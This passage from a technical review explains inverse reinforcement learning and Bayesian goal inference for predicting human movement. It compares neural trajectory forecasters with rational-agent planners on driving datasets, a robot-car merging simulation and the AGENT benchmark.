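Z(θ) = Σ_ζ′ exp(θ·f_ζ′)

where Z, the normalizing sum, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many distributions over paths have the same average feature counts as the recordings. Of these, this one has the maximum entropy, which means that it adds no further preferences between paths. The formula contains no β because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β, so recordings can reveal only the product of the two.

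The best weights are those that make the N recorded paths most probable. Their average log-likelihood is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ θ·f_ζᵢ − log Z(θ)

To improve the weights, the computer follows the gradient of L. The gradient of the first term is the average feature count in the recordings, written f̃. The gradient of log Z is the average feature count over all possible paths, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. This leaves

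∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ | θ) f_ζ

or observed counts minus expected counts. Suppose the recorded reaches spend an average of one step within 10 centimeters of the arm, while the model's reaches spend three. The difference is −2, so the weight on being near the arm goes down, and the model's next reaches keep farther away. Learning stops when the counts match. If every action has a certain outcome, the likelihood has no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

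Z takes the most computation because it sums over every path the person could have taken. With three possible moves per step, there are 59,049 paths of ten steps and about 3.5 billion paths of twenty. The sum also depends on the weights, so each update to the weights requires a new round of planning.

Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm works backward from the end and stores, for each state, the total weight of all the ways to finish from there, so it doesn't have to list the paths. A forward pass then computes the expected number of visits to each state. For twenty steps on a bench of 200 squares, each pass takes about 12,000 small operations. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that an earlier algorithm's approximate gradients made the learned rewards worse, and introduced an algorithm that computes exact gradients.

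This shortcut requires a manageable number of states. A human arm has about seven joint angles, and allowing only 20 settings for each gives 1.28 billion states. In a continuous space, the sum becomes an integral that is generally impossible to compute exactly. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) approximates it by generating a limited number of feasible trajectories and summing over those. The learned weights then depend partly on which trajectories the generator produces.

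The original test used taxi routes around Pittsburgh, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. Ziebart and colleagues described each route with 22 feature counts, covering road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They assumed that drivers' preferences do not depend on the destination, so every trip helped estimate the same weights. About 1,850 trips were enough for training. On 7,403 other trips, with the start and destination given, the predicted route matched 78.8 percent of the distance driven, compared with 72.4 percent for a model that chose the fastest route. The gain is modest because assuming that drivers want to save time already predicts most of the route.

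The same test shows that it matters whether a model applies noise to each action or to the whole path. The bench example applied the Boltzmann rule to one action at a time. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the cup, one around the right side of the box and two that start together on the left and split later. The action-by-action rule gives the right-hand route a probability of one half and each of the others one quarter, because the first choice is only between left and right. The whole-path rule gives each route one third. On the taxi trips, the whole-path model gave the real routes a higher average log probability than the action-by-action model (−6.85 compared with −7.91), though its best guess matched only slightly more of the distance (78.8 compared with 77.3 percent). With β = 1, a planner produces the whole-path version if the minimum in C_g is replaced with a "soft" minimum,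 −log Σₐ exp(−Q_g(s, a)), which counts every way of finishing and not just the best one.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the whole-path formula can make badly wrong predictions when actions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose the person could slide the tool across the bench instead of carrying it. One time in ten it arrives, which is worth 5 points more than carrying it. Otherwise it hits the robot arm, which loses 100 points. If we multiply each path's weight by its chance of happening, the successful slide gets 0.1 × e⁵, or about 15, compared with 1 for carrying the tool and almost nothing for the accident. The model would then predict that people will slide the tool and that it will arrive safely. Maximum causal entropy, the version described in the primer, averages over the outcomes before applying the exponential,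 so the slide scores about −90 and the model predicts that almost nobody will try it.

Even a perfect fit does not identify the one true reward function. If all rewards were zero, for example, any behavior would be optimal. Rival reward functions may also differ only in situations missing from the recordings. If nobody at the bench ever had to choose between leaning far over and passing close to the arm, we cannot infer that trade-off from the data. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assigns a probability to every reward function that fits, but Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that it had worked only in fairly simple environments.

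### When the person does not know everything

So far, the planner has assumed that the person knows where everything is. A partially observable Markov decision process drops this assumption. The person sees only part of the state and holds a belief b, a probability distribution over what the state might be, and acts on that. The robot then has to infer the goal and the belief together. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, use a formula of this form:

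P(g, b₀, …, bₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) P(b₀) ∏_τ π(a_τ | g, b_τ) P(b_τ | b_τ₋₁, s_τ)

The last factor describes how the person's belief changes with what they see. Summing over the beliefs gives the probability of each goal.

Suppose a colleague moves the tool from the right side of the open bench to the left, next to the cup, and there is an even chance that the person noticed. The person then takes one step right, where there is no longer anything to pick up. A model without beliefs has to treat this as a random slip, equally unlikely for either goal, so the cup and the tool stay at 0.5. A model with beliefs (and β = 1) compares three explanations:

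| Explanation | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the cup | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Wants the tool and knows that it moved | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Wants the tool and thinks that it is still on the right | 0.25 | 0.71 |

The tool is now the likely goal, at 0.81, and the robot can hand it over.

Modeling a person's beliefs makes the calculation much larger. If five objects can each be in any of six places, there are 7,776 possible arrangements, and a full belief assigns a probability to each. Zhang and colleagues keep a separate distribution for each object's location, which would take only 30 numbers here. When the person looks somewhere and the object isn't there, the update removes that place from the object's distribution.

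Planning is the harder problem, because the best plan may include looking around first. Baker and colleagues left beliefs out of their 2009 model partly because optimal planning under partial observation is computationally intractable. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) approximates this planning with a search from the state the agent believes to be true. In the paper's treasure-hunt game, 206 participants could explore a map themselves or pay less to watch a better-informed player. Across the maps, the number of steps people spent watching correlated with the model's prediction at 0.83. This is encouraging evidence that the approach can predict what people do, but the game had only three possible goals and a few hiding places.

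### Planners that search only part of the way

People also make mistakes because they have not thought a task through. Suppose someone reaches straight for the tool, finds its cord caught under the box, and goes back to lift the box. A model that assumes people plan the whole task in advance predicts that the person will lift the box first, so it can account for the direct reach only as noise. It also treats the retreat as evidence that the person does not want the tool.

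Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, put the limits into the planning itself. In their model, the person searches for a plan up to some budget, follows the partial plan, and searches again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. The budget is the number of states that the person considers. It varies randomly, and very large budgets are rare. The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising states first. It picks state s next with probability

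P(s) ∝ exp(−(c(s) + h(s, g)) / γ)

where c(s) is the cost so far, h(s, g) is a rough estimate of the cost still to come, and γ sets the noise.

To infer a person's goal, a program keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. Whenever the person moves, the program gives more weight to the guesses that fit the movement. Occasionally it drops the weak guesses, and it can propose new ones. It extends a plan only when the person has reached the end of it or left it, so it never has to solve the whole task for every goal in advance.

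Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this in a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three gems, one of which was the goal. The maze had about 100,000 states. The program needed 3.3 seconds to start, compared with 55 minutes for a Boltzmann model that tried to solve every goal first. Three quarters of the way through a path, the program ranked the right gem first in 74 percent of cases. The Boltzmann model did so in 33 percent, no better than chance, because its planner had still not converged.

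Most of that gap comes from computing time, not from a better account of behavior. The Boltzmann model reached 80 percent when it could concentrate on the states that the paths would visit, which no real observer could know. In a taxi task with only 125 states, the ordinary Boltzmann model finished its planning and did better late in the path, with 92 percent compared with 67.

The bounded planner came closer to human judgment. On ten paths that eight people also judged, its goal probabilities correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model with the advance information. When the agent in the maze turned back to fetch another key, people switched to the right gem, but this Boltzmann model kept a high probability on the wrong one because it treats undoing a step as ordinary noise. Many of the paths in the accuracy tests came from the bounded planner, which gave it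 an advantage, but it also did well on paths from five human players, ranking the right goal first in 79 percent of cases in the maze and 73 percent in a block-stacking task.

### What the builder has to decide

Every version requires a list of possible goals. With an exact planner, computing time grows in proportion to the list, since each goal needs its own set of costs. The list can grow much faster than the number of objects. Ten objects give ten goals, but if the person may pick up one object on the way to another, there are 90 more. Baker and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the task. A model with subgoals did better than their changing-goal model when people predicted a dot's future path from its earlier paths. If the builder leaves out a goal, the model can never assign it any probability, whatever the person does. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoToM*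 that builders have usually had to specify such possibilities by hand for each new domain.

A feature adds little computation if the model can calculate it from the current state and action. Penalizing jerky movement also requires the hand's previous velocity, so the planner has to include that velocity in the state. If the hand can have nine different velocities, the 200 squares become 1,800 states, and each planning run takes about nine times as long. Leaving the penalty out avoids this slowdown, but nothing in the model then favors smooth reaches.

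The choice of planner depends mostly on the number of states. Exact dynamic programming suits a small grid, where it computes the path cost from every square, so new queries need no further search. For larger tasks, a search such as A* explores only promising states but has to run again whenever the situation changes. For continuous movement, the builder usually has to sample candidate paths and accept the resulting errors.

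A fixed β adds no computing time, but the right value depends on the person, the task and the size of a step. Baker and colleagues best matched people's judgments of where a dot was heading with a β of 2.0 and a 25 percent chance at each step that the dot would change its goal. A robot can instead infer β along with the goal. Considering five values takes about five times as much computation, but a few clumsy movements can then lower the estimate of β rather than point to the wrong goal. However, no value of β can describe a person who errs in the same direction every time.

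## Testing both on changed driving situations, and switching between them

Two studies from the University of California, Berkeley compared learned forecasters and rational-agent models directly. Sun and colleagues tested both on recordings of real drivers. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) used both to steer a robot car next to a simulated driver.

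### New exits, new maps and noisy positions

Sun and colleagues used INTERACTION, a dataset of real traffic at places such as roundabouts and intersections. They cut the recordings into pieces of 40 time steps, with the first 10 steps (one second) as input and the next 30 (three seconds) as the future to predict.

The learned forecaster was based on *Social LSTM*. The rational-agent model learned its cost weights from the same recordings by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and a planner then minimized the cost. Because drivers avoid one another, the planner also needed forecasts for the surrounding cars. It started with the car farthest from the target car, assuming constant speed, and worked inward. It used a standard car-following formula for cars that were following another car and the learned costs for the rest.

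The first experiment trained only on cars that left a roundabout by one particular exit (1,948 examples) and tested on cars taking every exit. The second trained on all exits of that roundabout (39,764 examples) and tested on other maps. The third trained on all maps and added random noise to the observed positions at test time. The table gives the average displacement error in meters.

| Change at test time | Network, familiar data | Network, changed data | Planner, familiar data | Planner, changed data |
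|---|---|---|---|---|
| New exits | 0.53 | 2.96 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| New maps | 0.37 | 1.69 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Noisy positions | 0.36 | 7.09 | 0.82 | 1.04 |

On familiar data, the network's error was 27 to 57 percent lower than the planner's. When the driving situations changed, the network's error grew to between 4.6 and 20 times its former size, while the planner's rose by 11 to 29 percent.

The noise result is the most dramatic but probably the least important. When positions are recorded a tenth of a second apart, random errors of about 10 centimeters in each can make the calculated speed wrong by more than a meter per second, and the network had not been trained on data with such errors. Engineers could smooth the positions first, or add noise during training. New exits and new maps are harder to prepare for, because nobody can list all of them in advance.

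Both predictors also received the true route, including which exit the car would take. The experiments therefore tested how well each model predicts movement along a known route. They did not test whether the models could infer the driver's goal, which a rational-agent model can also get wrong. The planner treats the route as a hard constraint, whereas the network can ignore it, so part of the planner's advantage on new exits comes from being unable to choose the wrong exit.

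### How each predictor failed

Even on familiar data, when a car was standing still or creeping forward at a stop sign or in congestion, the network often wrongly predicted that it would drive on. Such moments were rare in the recordings. The planner predicted the stop correctly because its cost function includes stop signs and the distance to other cars.

The planner also failed at times on familiar data. Some recordings came with the wrong route, and the planner followed it, as it would follow a faulty map in a real car. In other cases, it produced unnatural movements. Sun and colleagues attribute these either to the cost function omitting things drivers care about or to the search stopping at a poor solution.

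When the exits changed, the network predicted sharp turns toward the exit it had trained on, or paths straight through obstacles. On new maps, its predicted paths sometimes left the road. The planner's errors under noise were milder. It misjudged the car's speed and heading, for example by predicting much too low a speed. For a robot, this difference matters as much as the averages. The robot can still tell which space to keep clear from a forecast that follows the right road too slowly, but not from one that turns toward the wrong exit.

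### Detecting when to switch

Since the network was better on familiar data and the planner on changed data, Sun and colleagues built a hybrid that uses the network by default and switches to the planner when a detector predicts that the network will fail. They compared four detectors.

The ensemble detector trains five copies of the network on the same data, each with a different random starting point and order of examples. The hybrid switches when the copies' predictions of where the car will end up differ too much. The GAN detector uses the discriminator, the part of a generative adversarial network that learns to tell real inputs from artificial ones. If a new input does not look like real training data, the hybrid switches.

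The classifier takes the situation and the network's forecast as input. It is trained on the network's forecasts for the training data and learns to flag those whose error was more than two standard deviations above the mean. The online check observes a few steps of actual movement and switches models if the forecast gave that movement too little probability. It is based on methods that lower β when a person's actions fit a rational-agent model badly.

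The next table gives the error on changed data, again in meters.

| When the hybrid switches to the planner | New exits | New maps | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.96 | 1.69 | 7.09 |
| Always | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Ensemble disagrees | 1.27 | 0.94 | 2.27 |
| GAN finds the input unfamiliar | 0.91 | not reported | 1.46 |
| Classifier flags the forecast | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| Online check after 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.52 |
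| Online check after 30 steps | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

On familiar data, every hybrid's error was lower than the network's or at most 4 centimeters higher. On changed data, every hybrid did far better than the network alone. The planner alone was harder to beat, and the ensemble did worse than it on both new exits and noise. The classifier did clearly better than the planner on exits and maps and roughly matched it on noise. A hybrid can outperform both of its parts because the network still predicts better than the planner in some of the changed cases.

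The ensemble missed failures because its members often made the same mistake. Suppose we train five networks on reaches that all end at the cup, and the person then reaches for the tool. All five predict the cup, so their disagreement is close to zero while their error is large. Many different networks could fit the training data, and ideally the ensemble would contain five that differ. Sun and colleagues suspect that the usual training method produces similar networks even from different starting points. A more varied ensemble might therefore do better. They also found that the results depended heavily on how they measured disagreement.

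The GAN detector missed cases for another reason. It used only a car's past movement, not the road, and many cars in the test data had moved much like cars in the training data. For example, a car about to take a new exit may approach the roundabout the same way as any other car.

The classifier did well even though it had trained only on familiar situations. The network had failed often enough in those situations for the classifier to learn what bad forecasts look like, such as a path that leaves the road or continues past a stop sign. The same kinds of errors also appear on new maps. This method cannot catch a forecast that is wrong but plausible. At the bench, it might flag a forecast that the hand will pass through the box, but not a forecast of a smooth reach to the cup when the person wants the tool.

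The 30-step check identified every failure, but only after the three seconds being forecast had passed, because it compares the whole 30-step forecast with the whole outcome. The forecast errors from switching with this check are therefore best read as an estimate of what near-perfect switching could achieve. After 5 steps, or half a second, the check classified only 52 to 75 percent of familiar cases correctly, and 85 to 95 percent of changed ones, because right and wrong forecasts often still look alike. Sun and colleagues recommend the check as a fallback behind a faster detector.

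Delay remains a problem for newer detectors. In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) point out that failures often go unnoticed because the forecasts still look plausible and the network's reported uncertainty does not rise. They treat this as detecting a change in the stream of prediction errors, which lets them prove limits on both the delay and the rate of false alarms. Accepting weaker evidence shortens the delay but makes false alarms more common. In tests of a related detector, *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports an average delay of 8.2 steps when the detector has exact information about how errors behave after the change, and 12.4 steps when it has none.

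*Forecasting the Past* (2026) instead measures how strongly an input would change the weights in a network's last layer. In simulated driving at an intersection, this score ranked a collision case above a safe one 96 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for detectors that reconstruct the input (50 percent would be chance). When cars merged, the methods all scored 99.9 percent, because collisions there looked very different from normal driving. A detector's score on one kind of change is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

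Switching also assumes that the planner is better in the situations where the network is bad. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (2024) avoids this assumption by training a router network on comparisons of both forecasts with the true outcome. The router then picks the forecast that seems likely to be more accurate, although the alternative to the learned forecaster is only a rule that extrapolates the current velocity. *SAH-Drive* (2025), a system that plans a car's own path, reverses the usual order by relying mostly on rules in ordinary traffic and turning to a learned planner in unusual situations. In its overtaking example, the learned planner was active 7 percent of the time in a regular scene and 43 percent in a rare one. Rules cover only the rare situations that their builders foresaw, so the rarity of a situation is not enough reason to trust the planner.

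### Evidence from newer forecasters

No one appears to have repeated the 2021 experiment with a forecaster from 2025 or 2026 and a planner that learned its costs from data. The closest later work uses planners with hand-written rules, and its results are mixed.

In *RuleFuser*, Patrikar, Veer and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on driving in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where people drive on the left. The other predictor scores candidate paths by seven traffic rules, from avoiding collisions down to staying aligned with the lane, and converts the scores to probabilities with the Boltzmann formula. It is a rational-agent model in this sense, but nobody fitted its rewards to recorded driving.

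| | Network | Rules | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE in Boston | 0.47 m | 1.30 m | 0.54 m |
| ADE in Singapore | 0.88 m | 1.21 m | 0.92 m |
| Forecasts that leave the road in Singapore | 0.90% | 0.01% | 0.51% |

The network's error almost doubled, but its distance error was still lower than that of the rules. This contradicts the reversal that Sun and colleagues found. Knowing the route does not explain the difference, because the network also had the lower error in Singapore (0.76 meters compared with 1.08) in a separate test where both models planned the car's own path and were given its route. The planner's fixed rules may fit drivers worse than learned costs would. The network is also stronger, and it starts from the same list of drivable candidate paths as the rules, which probably prevents some extreme errors.

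The rules did better on other measures. Their forecasts almost never left the road, and in both cities they did better on a score that penalizes giving little probability to the candidate path closest to the true one. The network picked that candidate far more often, but it was apparently too confident when it was wrong.

*RuleFuser* blends the two predictors gradually. The rules supply a fixed number of imaginary past examples, and the network adds more when the situation is more familiar. Suppose the rules supply 2 examples of a cup reach and 8 of a tool reach. In a familiar situation, the network might add 90 cup reaches and 10 tool reaches, which gives the cup a probability of 92/110, or 0.84. In an unfamiliar one, it might add only 0.9 and 0.1, which gives the cup 2.9/11, or 0.26. The engineer can set the number of imaginary examples without retraining. *Multi-Predictor Fusion* (2023),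 an earlier method of the same kind, also lets engineers adjust the rules without changing the network.

The blend depends on how well the network estimates familiarity. In Singapore, the average number of examples the network added fell only to about 28 percent of the Boston level. The blend therefore stayed close to the network's accuracy, but it also kept more than half of the network's off-road forecasts.

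*Online Aggregation of Trajectory Predictors* (Tong, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports a result closer to the 2021 reversal. It combines three transformers, trained on Boston, Singapore and Las Vegas, with a rule-based predictor like the one in *RuleFuser*. After each step, the method compares all the forecasts with what the driver did and shifts weight toward the predictors that did best. On recordings from another company, Lyft, the transformers did poorly but the rule-based predictor still did well, so the method quickly shifted the weight to it.

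In Pittsburgh, the rule-based predictor had a poor average error, yet the method still often favored it. This predictor first guesses which lane a driver wants and then plans to stay in it. When the guess was right, it usually predicted well, but a wrong guess led to a very large error, and a few of these dominated the average. The weak point was inferring the driver's goal, a step Sun and colleagues had removed from their test by supplying the route.

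Newer networks also seem to degrade less than the 2021 one. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) trained four transformers on about 45,000 Waymo scenes and reserved unusual scenes for testing. Some of these had unfamiliar road layouts, some were especially dangerous, and some originally contained many irrelevant road users, whom the researchers deleted. The minADE over six predictions rose by 9 to 35 percent, compared with changes of about 1 percent when the researchers chose test scenes at random. These increases are far smaller than the fivefold increases of 2021, but all the scenes came from one dataset, and minADE is a lenient score. In the dangerous scenes, predicted collisions rose by 21 to 45 percent.

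Navarro and colleagues did not test a planner, so their study cannot show which family is better. It does show that a forecaster with a stable error is not necessarily accurate. On new road layouts, the error of a simple network that received only the car's own past path rose from 2.70 to 2.71 meters. The best transformer's error rose more, from 1.04 to 1.15 meters, but was still less than half the simple network's.

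### A robot that has to influence the driver

Swamy and colleagues asked which predictor leads to better robot behavior. In their simulation, a robot car drives in the middle of three lanes, and two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. A simulated human driver is behind the robot, in the middle or left lane. The robot can wait for the driver to pass, or merge into the left lane and rely on the driver to slow down. Merging brings more reward because the robot loses less time.

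The simulated driver plans five steps ahead and weighs progress against collisions, lane edges, the edge of the road and harsh control. The rational-agent model had exactly this structure, so it needed to learn only the weights. The learned forecaster was a network with three layers of 128 units. Its inputs were the recent movements of both cars and the robot's plan. Both predictors first received recordings of the driver alone on the road, then recordings in which the robot drove past at constant speed.

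The rational-agent model led to successful merges almost from the start, and more data improved them. With the network, the robot kept waiting for the driver to pass, no matter how many of these recordings it received. The reason lies in how the robot improves its plan. Let u_R be the robot's plan, u_H the predicted response and R the robot's reward. A small change in the plan changes the reward by

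dR/du_R = ∂R/∂u_R + (∂R/∂u_H)(du_H/du_R)

The last factor, du_H/du_R, is the robot's influence on the driver. In recordings of a driver alone, the robot's plan has no effect on the driver, so the network learned an influence close to zero. The robot's planner therefore did not predict that the driver would make room. The rational-agent model includes the driver's wish to avoid collisions, so its planner predicts that the driver will brake for a merging car even if no recording shows this.

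The recordings of a robot at constant speed did not help the network much because they contained only mild reactions. Swamy and colleagues then let the robot drive with the current network, recorded the results and retrained, a procedure similar to DAgger. This also failed. The robot never tried to merge, so the new recordings contained no examples of a driver yielding for the network to learn from. A robot arm that always waits for the person would have the same problem.

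The network matched the rational-agent model only when it also received recordings of a robot that already behaved optimally, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. A real robot would not have such recordings, but recordings of people merging in front of one another might sometimes replace them. A third method, which learned the robot's behavior by trial and error without predicting the driver, needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse.

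The rational-agent model's success was also partly luck. Recordings of a driver alone on the road don't show how much the driver wants to avoid other cars, but the weight on the feature for avoiding them happened to stay above zero after the initial training. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that with a different starting value, and no recordings of drivers reacting, the model would have failed as the network did. A built-in feature lets a model extrapolate from mild reactions to strong ones, but only if the feature has a reasonable weight.

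### Wrong predictions and better plans

The comparison so far favors the rational-agent model because its assumptions were exactly right. Swamy and colleagues therefore created eight versions of the simulated driver without changing the model's assumptions. Some drivers had blind spots, planned only one step ahead, or swerved as soon as the robot angled toward their lane. Others could brake and turn only half as hard, disliked having cars in their blind spot, were more sensitive to cars ahead than beside them, or panicked and stopped when another car came close. The last aggressively tried to stay in front of the robot.

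The rational-agent model did better for all of these drivers when there was little data. With more data, the network caught up in most cases but did not overtake it. This is surprising because a flexible model should eventually do better than one with false assumptions. It happened because the robot's planner also planned only a few steps ahead, and some wrong predictions compensated for this.

With the aggressive driver, a wrong prediction can lead to a better result. Suppose that over the next five steps, the robot loses 2 points if it waits, 1 if it merges and the driver yields, and 4 if it merges and the driver does not yield. If it waits, it also loses another 6 points later, beyond the planner's horizon. Given an accurate prediction that the driver will not yield, the planner compares 4 with 2, so the robot waits and loses 8 points in all. The rational-agent model wrongly predicts that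 the driver will yield, so the planner compares 1 with 2, and the robot merges and loses 4.

These points are invented, but the robot in the study merged for this reason. The result depends on the reward the researchers chose for the robot, and cutting in front of an aggressive driver is not a good goal on a real road. In another task, or with a planner that looks further ahead, the same wrong prediction could cause a crash. Swamy and colleagues expect that a network with enough suitable data would usually perform better.

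An earlier version of the task had the opposite problem. The robot approached from behind and tried to get the driver to move aside. Almost any prediction, right or wrong, led to the correct plan, so the task could not distinguish good predictors from bad ones.

Finally, Swamy and colleagues used the predictors trained on the original driver with the changed drivers, without retraining. The rational-agent model generally transferred better. Three of the changes made the driver slower, which made merging even more rewarding, and the model kept predicting that a merge would work. The network's forecasts became poor because the slower driver produced inputs unlike those in training. Both predictors performed as well as before with the two drivers who behaved most like the original.

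This evidence comes from a small network, one traffic scene and drivers that the researchers programmed. Even the changed drivers were mostly still planners with a reward function, so they may fit a rational-agent model better than real people do. The finding that accurate predictions are not always useful is more general, and later work with real recordings and larger networks supports it.

In *Closing the Loop* (2025), Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues connected several predictors to two planners for a driverless car. One planner uses only the most likely forecast. The other, a contingency planner, prepares for several possible futures and delays choosing between them. They scored the driving from 0 to 1 on a combination of safety, progress and comfort.

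| Predictor | minADE, K = 6 | Score with single-forecast planner | Score with contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True future | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Simple extrapolation | 2.23 m | 0.697 | 0.748 |

Wayformer, a transformer, had the lowest error of the real predictors, but the contingency planner drove best with MTR-Mini, even though MTR-Mini has 86 percent fewer parameters than the full MTR. With the single-forecast planner, simple extrapolation scored as well as MTR, though it led to more collisions. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute part of this to how consistent the forecasts are over time. If a forecast jumps between two options, a planner that follows only the most likely one has to keep changing course, so a steady but less accurate forecast can work better.

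The test used only 50 scenes, so one collision changes the collision rate by 2 percentage points, and small differences in score mean little. The other cars also replayed their recorded paths whatever the driverless car did, so the study cannot measure the driverless car's influence on other drivers, which decided the outcome in the merging task.

The same gap may affect robots that train with simulated people. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) compares rule-based and data-driven human models for this purpose, in highway driving and object handovers. Its title is a warning that a more realistic model is not necessarily more useful to learn from.

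Prediction error is a better guide to driving performance when the models are closely related. Baniodeh and colleagues found that as they trained Waymo's forecaster with more computation, its failures in closed-loop driving fell along with its prediction error. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, this relationship does not hold across different architectures. A network and a planner differ more than two network architectures do, and Sun and colleagues did not test how a robot would act on forecasts from either one. An engineer choosing between them for the workbench would need to run each with the arm's own planner, beside people who can react to the arm.

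## Why goals and costs carry over to new situations, and when they do not

When Sun and colleagues tested a network and a planner on new exits and new maps, the planner lost far less accuracy than the network. We would generally expect this because people want much the same things when the layout around them changes, and a planner can compute how they would pursue those things in the new layout. The planner therefore needs a description of the new layout but no recordings from it.

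Suppose that in every recording at the bench, the cup is on the left. The rules "the hand goes left" and "the hand goes to the cup" then fit the recordings equally well, and their predictions differ only once someone moves the cup. A network could learn either rule, but a rational-agent model can learn only the one about the cup, because its goals are objects, not directions.

### Changed situations and changed responses

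Let x be the situation, such as the positions of the cup, the box and the hand, and let y be the movement that follows. The recordings come from a joint distribution with two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

Distribution shift can affect either part. A shift in situations changes only p(x), and a shift in responses changes p(y | x).

The transfer argument covers only shifts in situations. A rational-agent model assumes that one small set of weights θ determines the response to every layout:

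p(y | x) = π(y | x, θ)

Estimating θ from the old layouts therefore also determines the predictions for new ones. A network also uses the same weights for every input, but it has so many that very different sets of weights can match the recordings and still give different predictions for all other inputs. If people's responses change, θ is out of date, and the planner will apply the old preferences to every layout.

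Whether a shift is in situations or in responses depends partly on the model's inputs. If a left-handed colleague sits down and the model has no input for handedness, the shift is in responses. If the builder adds handedness to x and gives each hand its own reaching costs, the same event is a shift in situations, which the planner may be able to handle.

### Where the argument can fail

A rational-agent model infers a person's current goal from their latest movements, so it is not a serious problem that goals change from minute to minute. Only the costs have to carry over, but they can change too. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) includes costs that depend on the relationship between two people, in addition to the usual value of the goal and physical effort. If people weigh their actions this way, costs estimated from two friends who freely reach across each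 other will give wrong predictions when a stranger replaces one of them.

The planning step also requires old recordings with enough information to set every cost that matters in the new layout. Suppose a box 10 centimeters high now stands between the hand and the cup. Going around it adds 12 centimeters to the reach, and going over it means lifting the hand 10 centimeters. If each centimeter of lifting bothers the person as much as λ centimeters of sideways movement, they will go over the box when 10λ is less than 12, or λ is below 1.2. Recordings from a flat bench contain no lifts, so they can't show whether λ is 0.5 or 3. The planner will still produce a path, but whether it goes over or around the box will depend on λ's starting value. The weight on avoiding other cars in Swamy and colleagues' simulation had the same weakness.

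### AGENT: new obstacles, unchanged preferences

Infants can solve a version of the moved-cup problem. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1998 experiment by Woodward in which infants of five and nine months watched a hand repeatedly reach for a ball on the left and ignore a bear on the right. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer when the hand made the familiar reach to the left, now for the bear. Developmental psychologists take longer looking as a sign of a violated expectation, so the infants apparently expected the hand to go for the same toy rather than to the same place.

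*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) turned experiments of this kind into a test for machines. In each trial, a model first receives one or more animations of an agent, a simple shape such as a cone or a cube, moving among objects and obstacles. It then rates how surprising the same agent's behavior is in a test video, usually set in a changed scene. Test videos come in pairs that follow the same animations. In one video of each pair, the agent behaves as its past behavior suggests, and in the other it does not. A model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it rates the surprising video higher, so guessing scores 0.5.

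The trials cover four scenarios:

- **Goal preferences.** The agent has always gone to one of two objects, and the objects may now have swapped places.
- **Action efficiency.** The agent used to jump over a wall, and the wall has gone or changed.
- **Unobserved constraints.** The agent takes a curved path behind a screen, and the screen then falls to reveal an obstacle that explains the detour, or one that does not.
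- **Cost-reward trade-offs.** The agent has crossed a harder obstacle for one object than for the other, and both objects are now available.

Each scenario has two to five types of trial, which differ in details such as the size of a wall. The training set contains 1,920 trials, all with unsurprising endings.

The rational-agent model in the study rebuilds each scene in a physics engine and searches for a path that maximizes the reward of the object reached minus the cost of the force used. It keeps a probability distribution over physical quantities such as gravity and friction, over the reward of each object and over the cost weights. The training trials set this distribution, and the earlier videos in each trial adjust it to the agent in question. The probability of an observed path falls with its distance D from the planned one:

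P(path | physics, rewards, costs) = exp(−β D(path, planned path)), with β = 0.2

The surprise rating is the expected value of D. The Boltzmann rule at the bench differs because it penalizes a path's extra cost rather than its distance from the best path.

The competing model, ToMnet-G, is a neural network that compresses the earlier videos into a vector describing the agent. It predicts a path from this vector and the start of the test scene, and its surprise rating is the gap between the predicted and actual paths.

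| Training data | Inverse planning | Network |
|---|---|---|
| All trial types | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| One type left out, tested on that type | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| One scenario left out, tested on that scenario | 0.94 | 0.71 |

An individual human rater scored 0.91. The network matched this on familiar trial types, but partly through a shortcut. In two of the four types of preference trial, the less preferred object was also harder to reach, so predicting that the agent would avoid the harder obstacle was enough, and the network got every pair right. In the other two types, both objects took equal effort to reach, so the answer depended only on the agent's earlier choices. The network scored 0.57 and 0.67 on these, and the planner scored 0.97 and 1.0.

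One of the left-out trial types shows most clearly what the network failed to learn. In its surprising videos, the agent passes straight through a wall. Without such trials in training, the network got 5 percent of the pairs right, because its predicted path was nearly always closer to the impossible route than to the possible one. The planner got all the pairs right.

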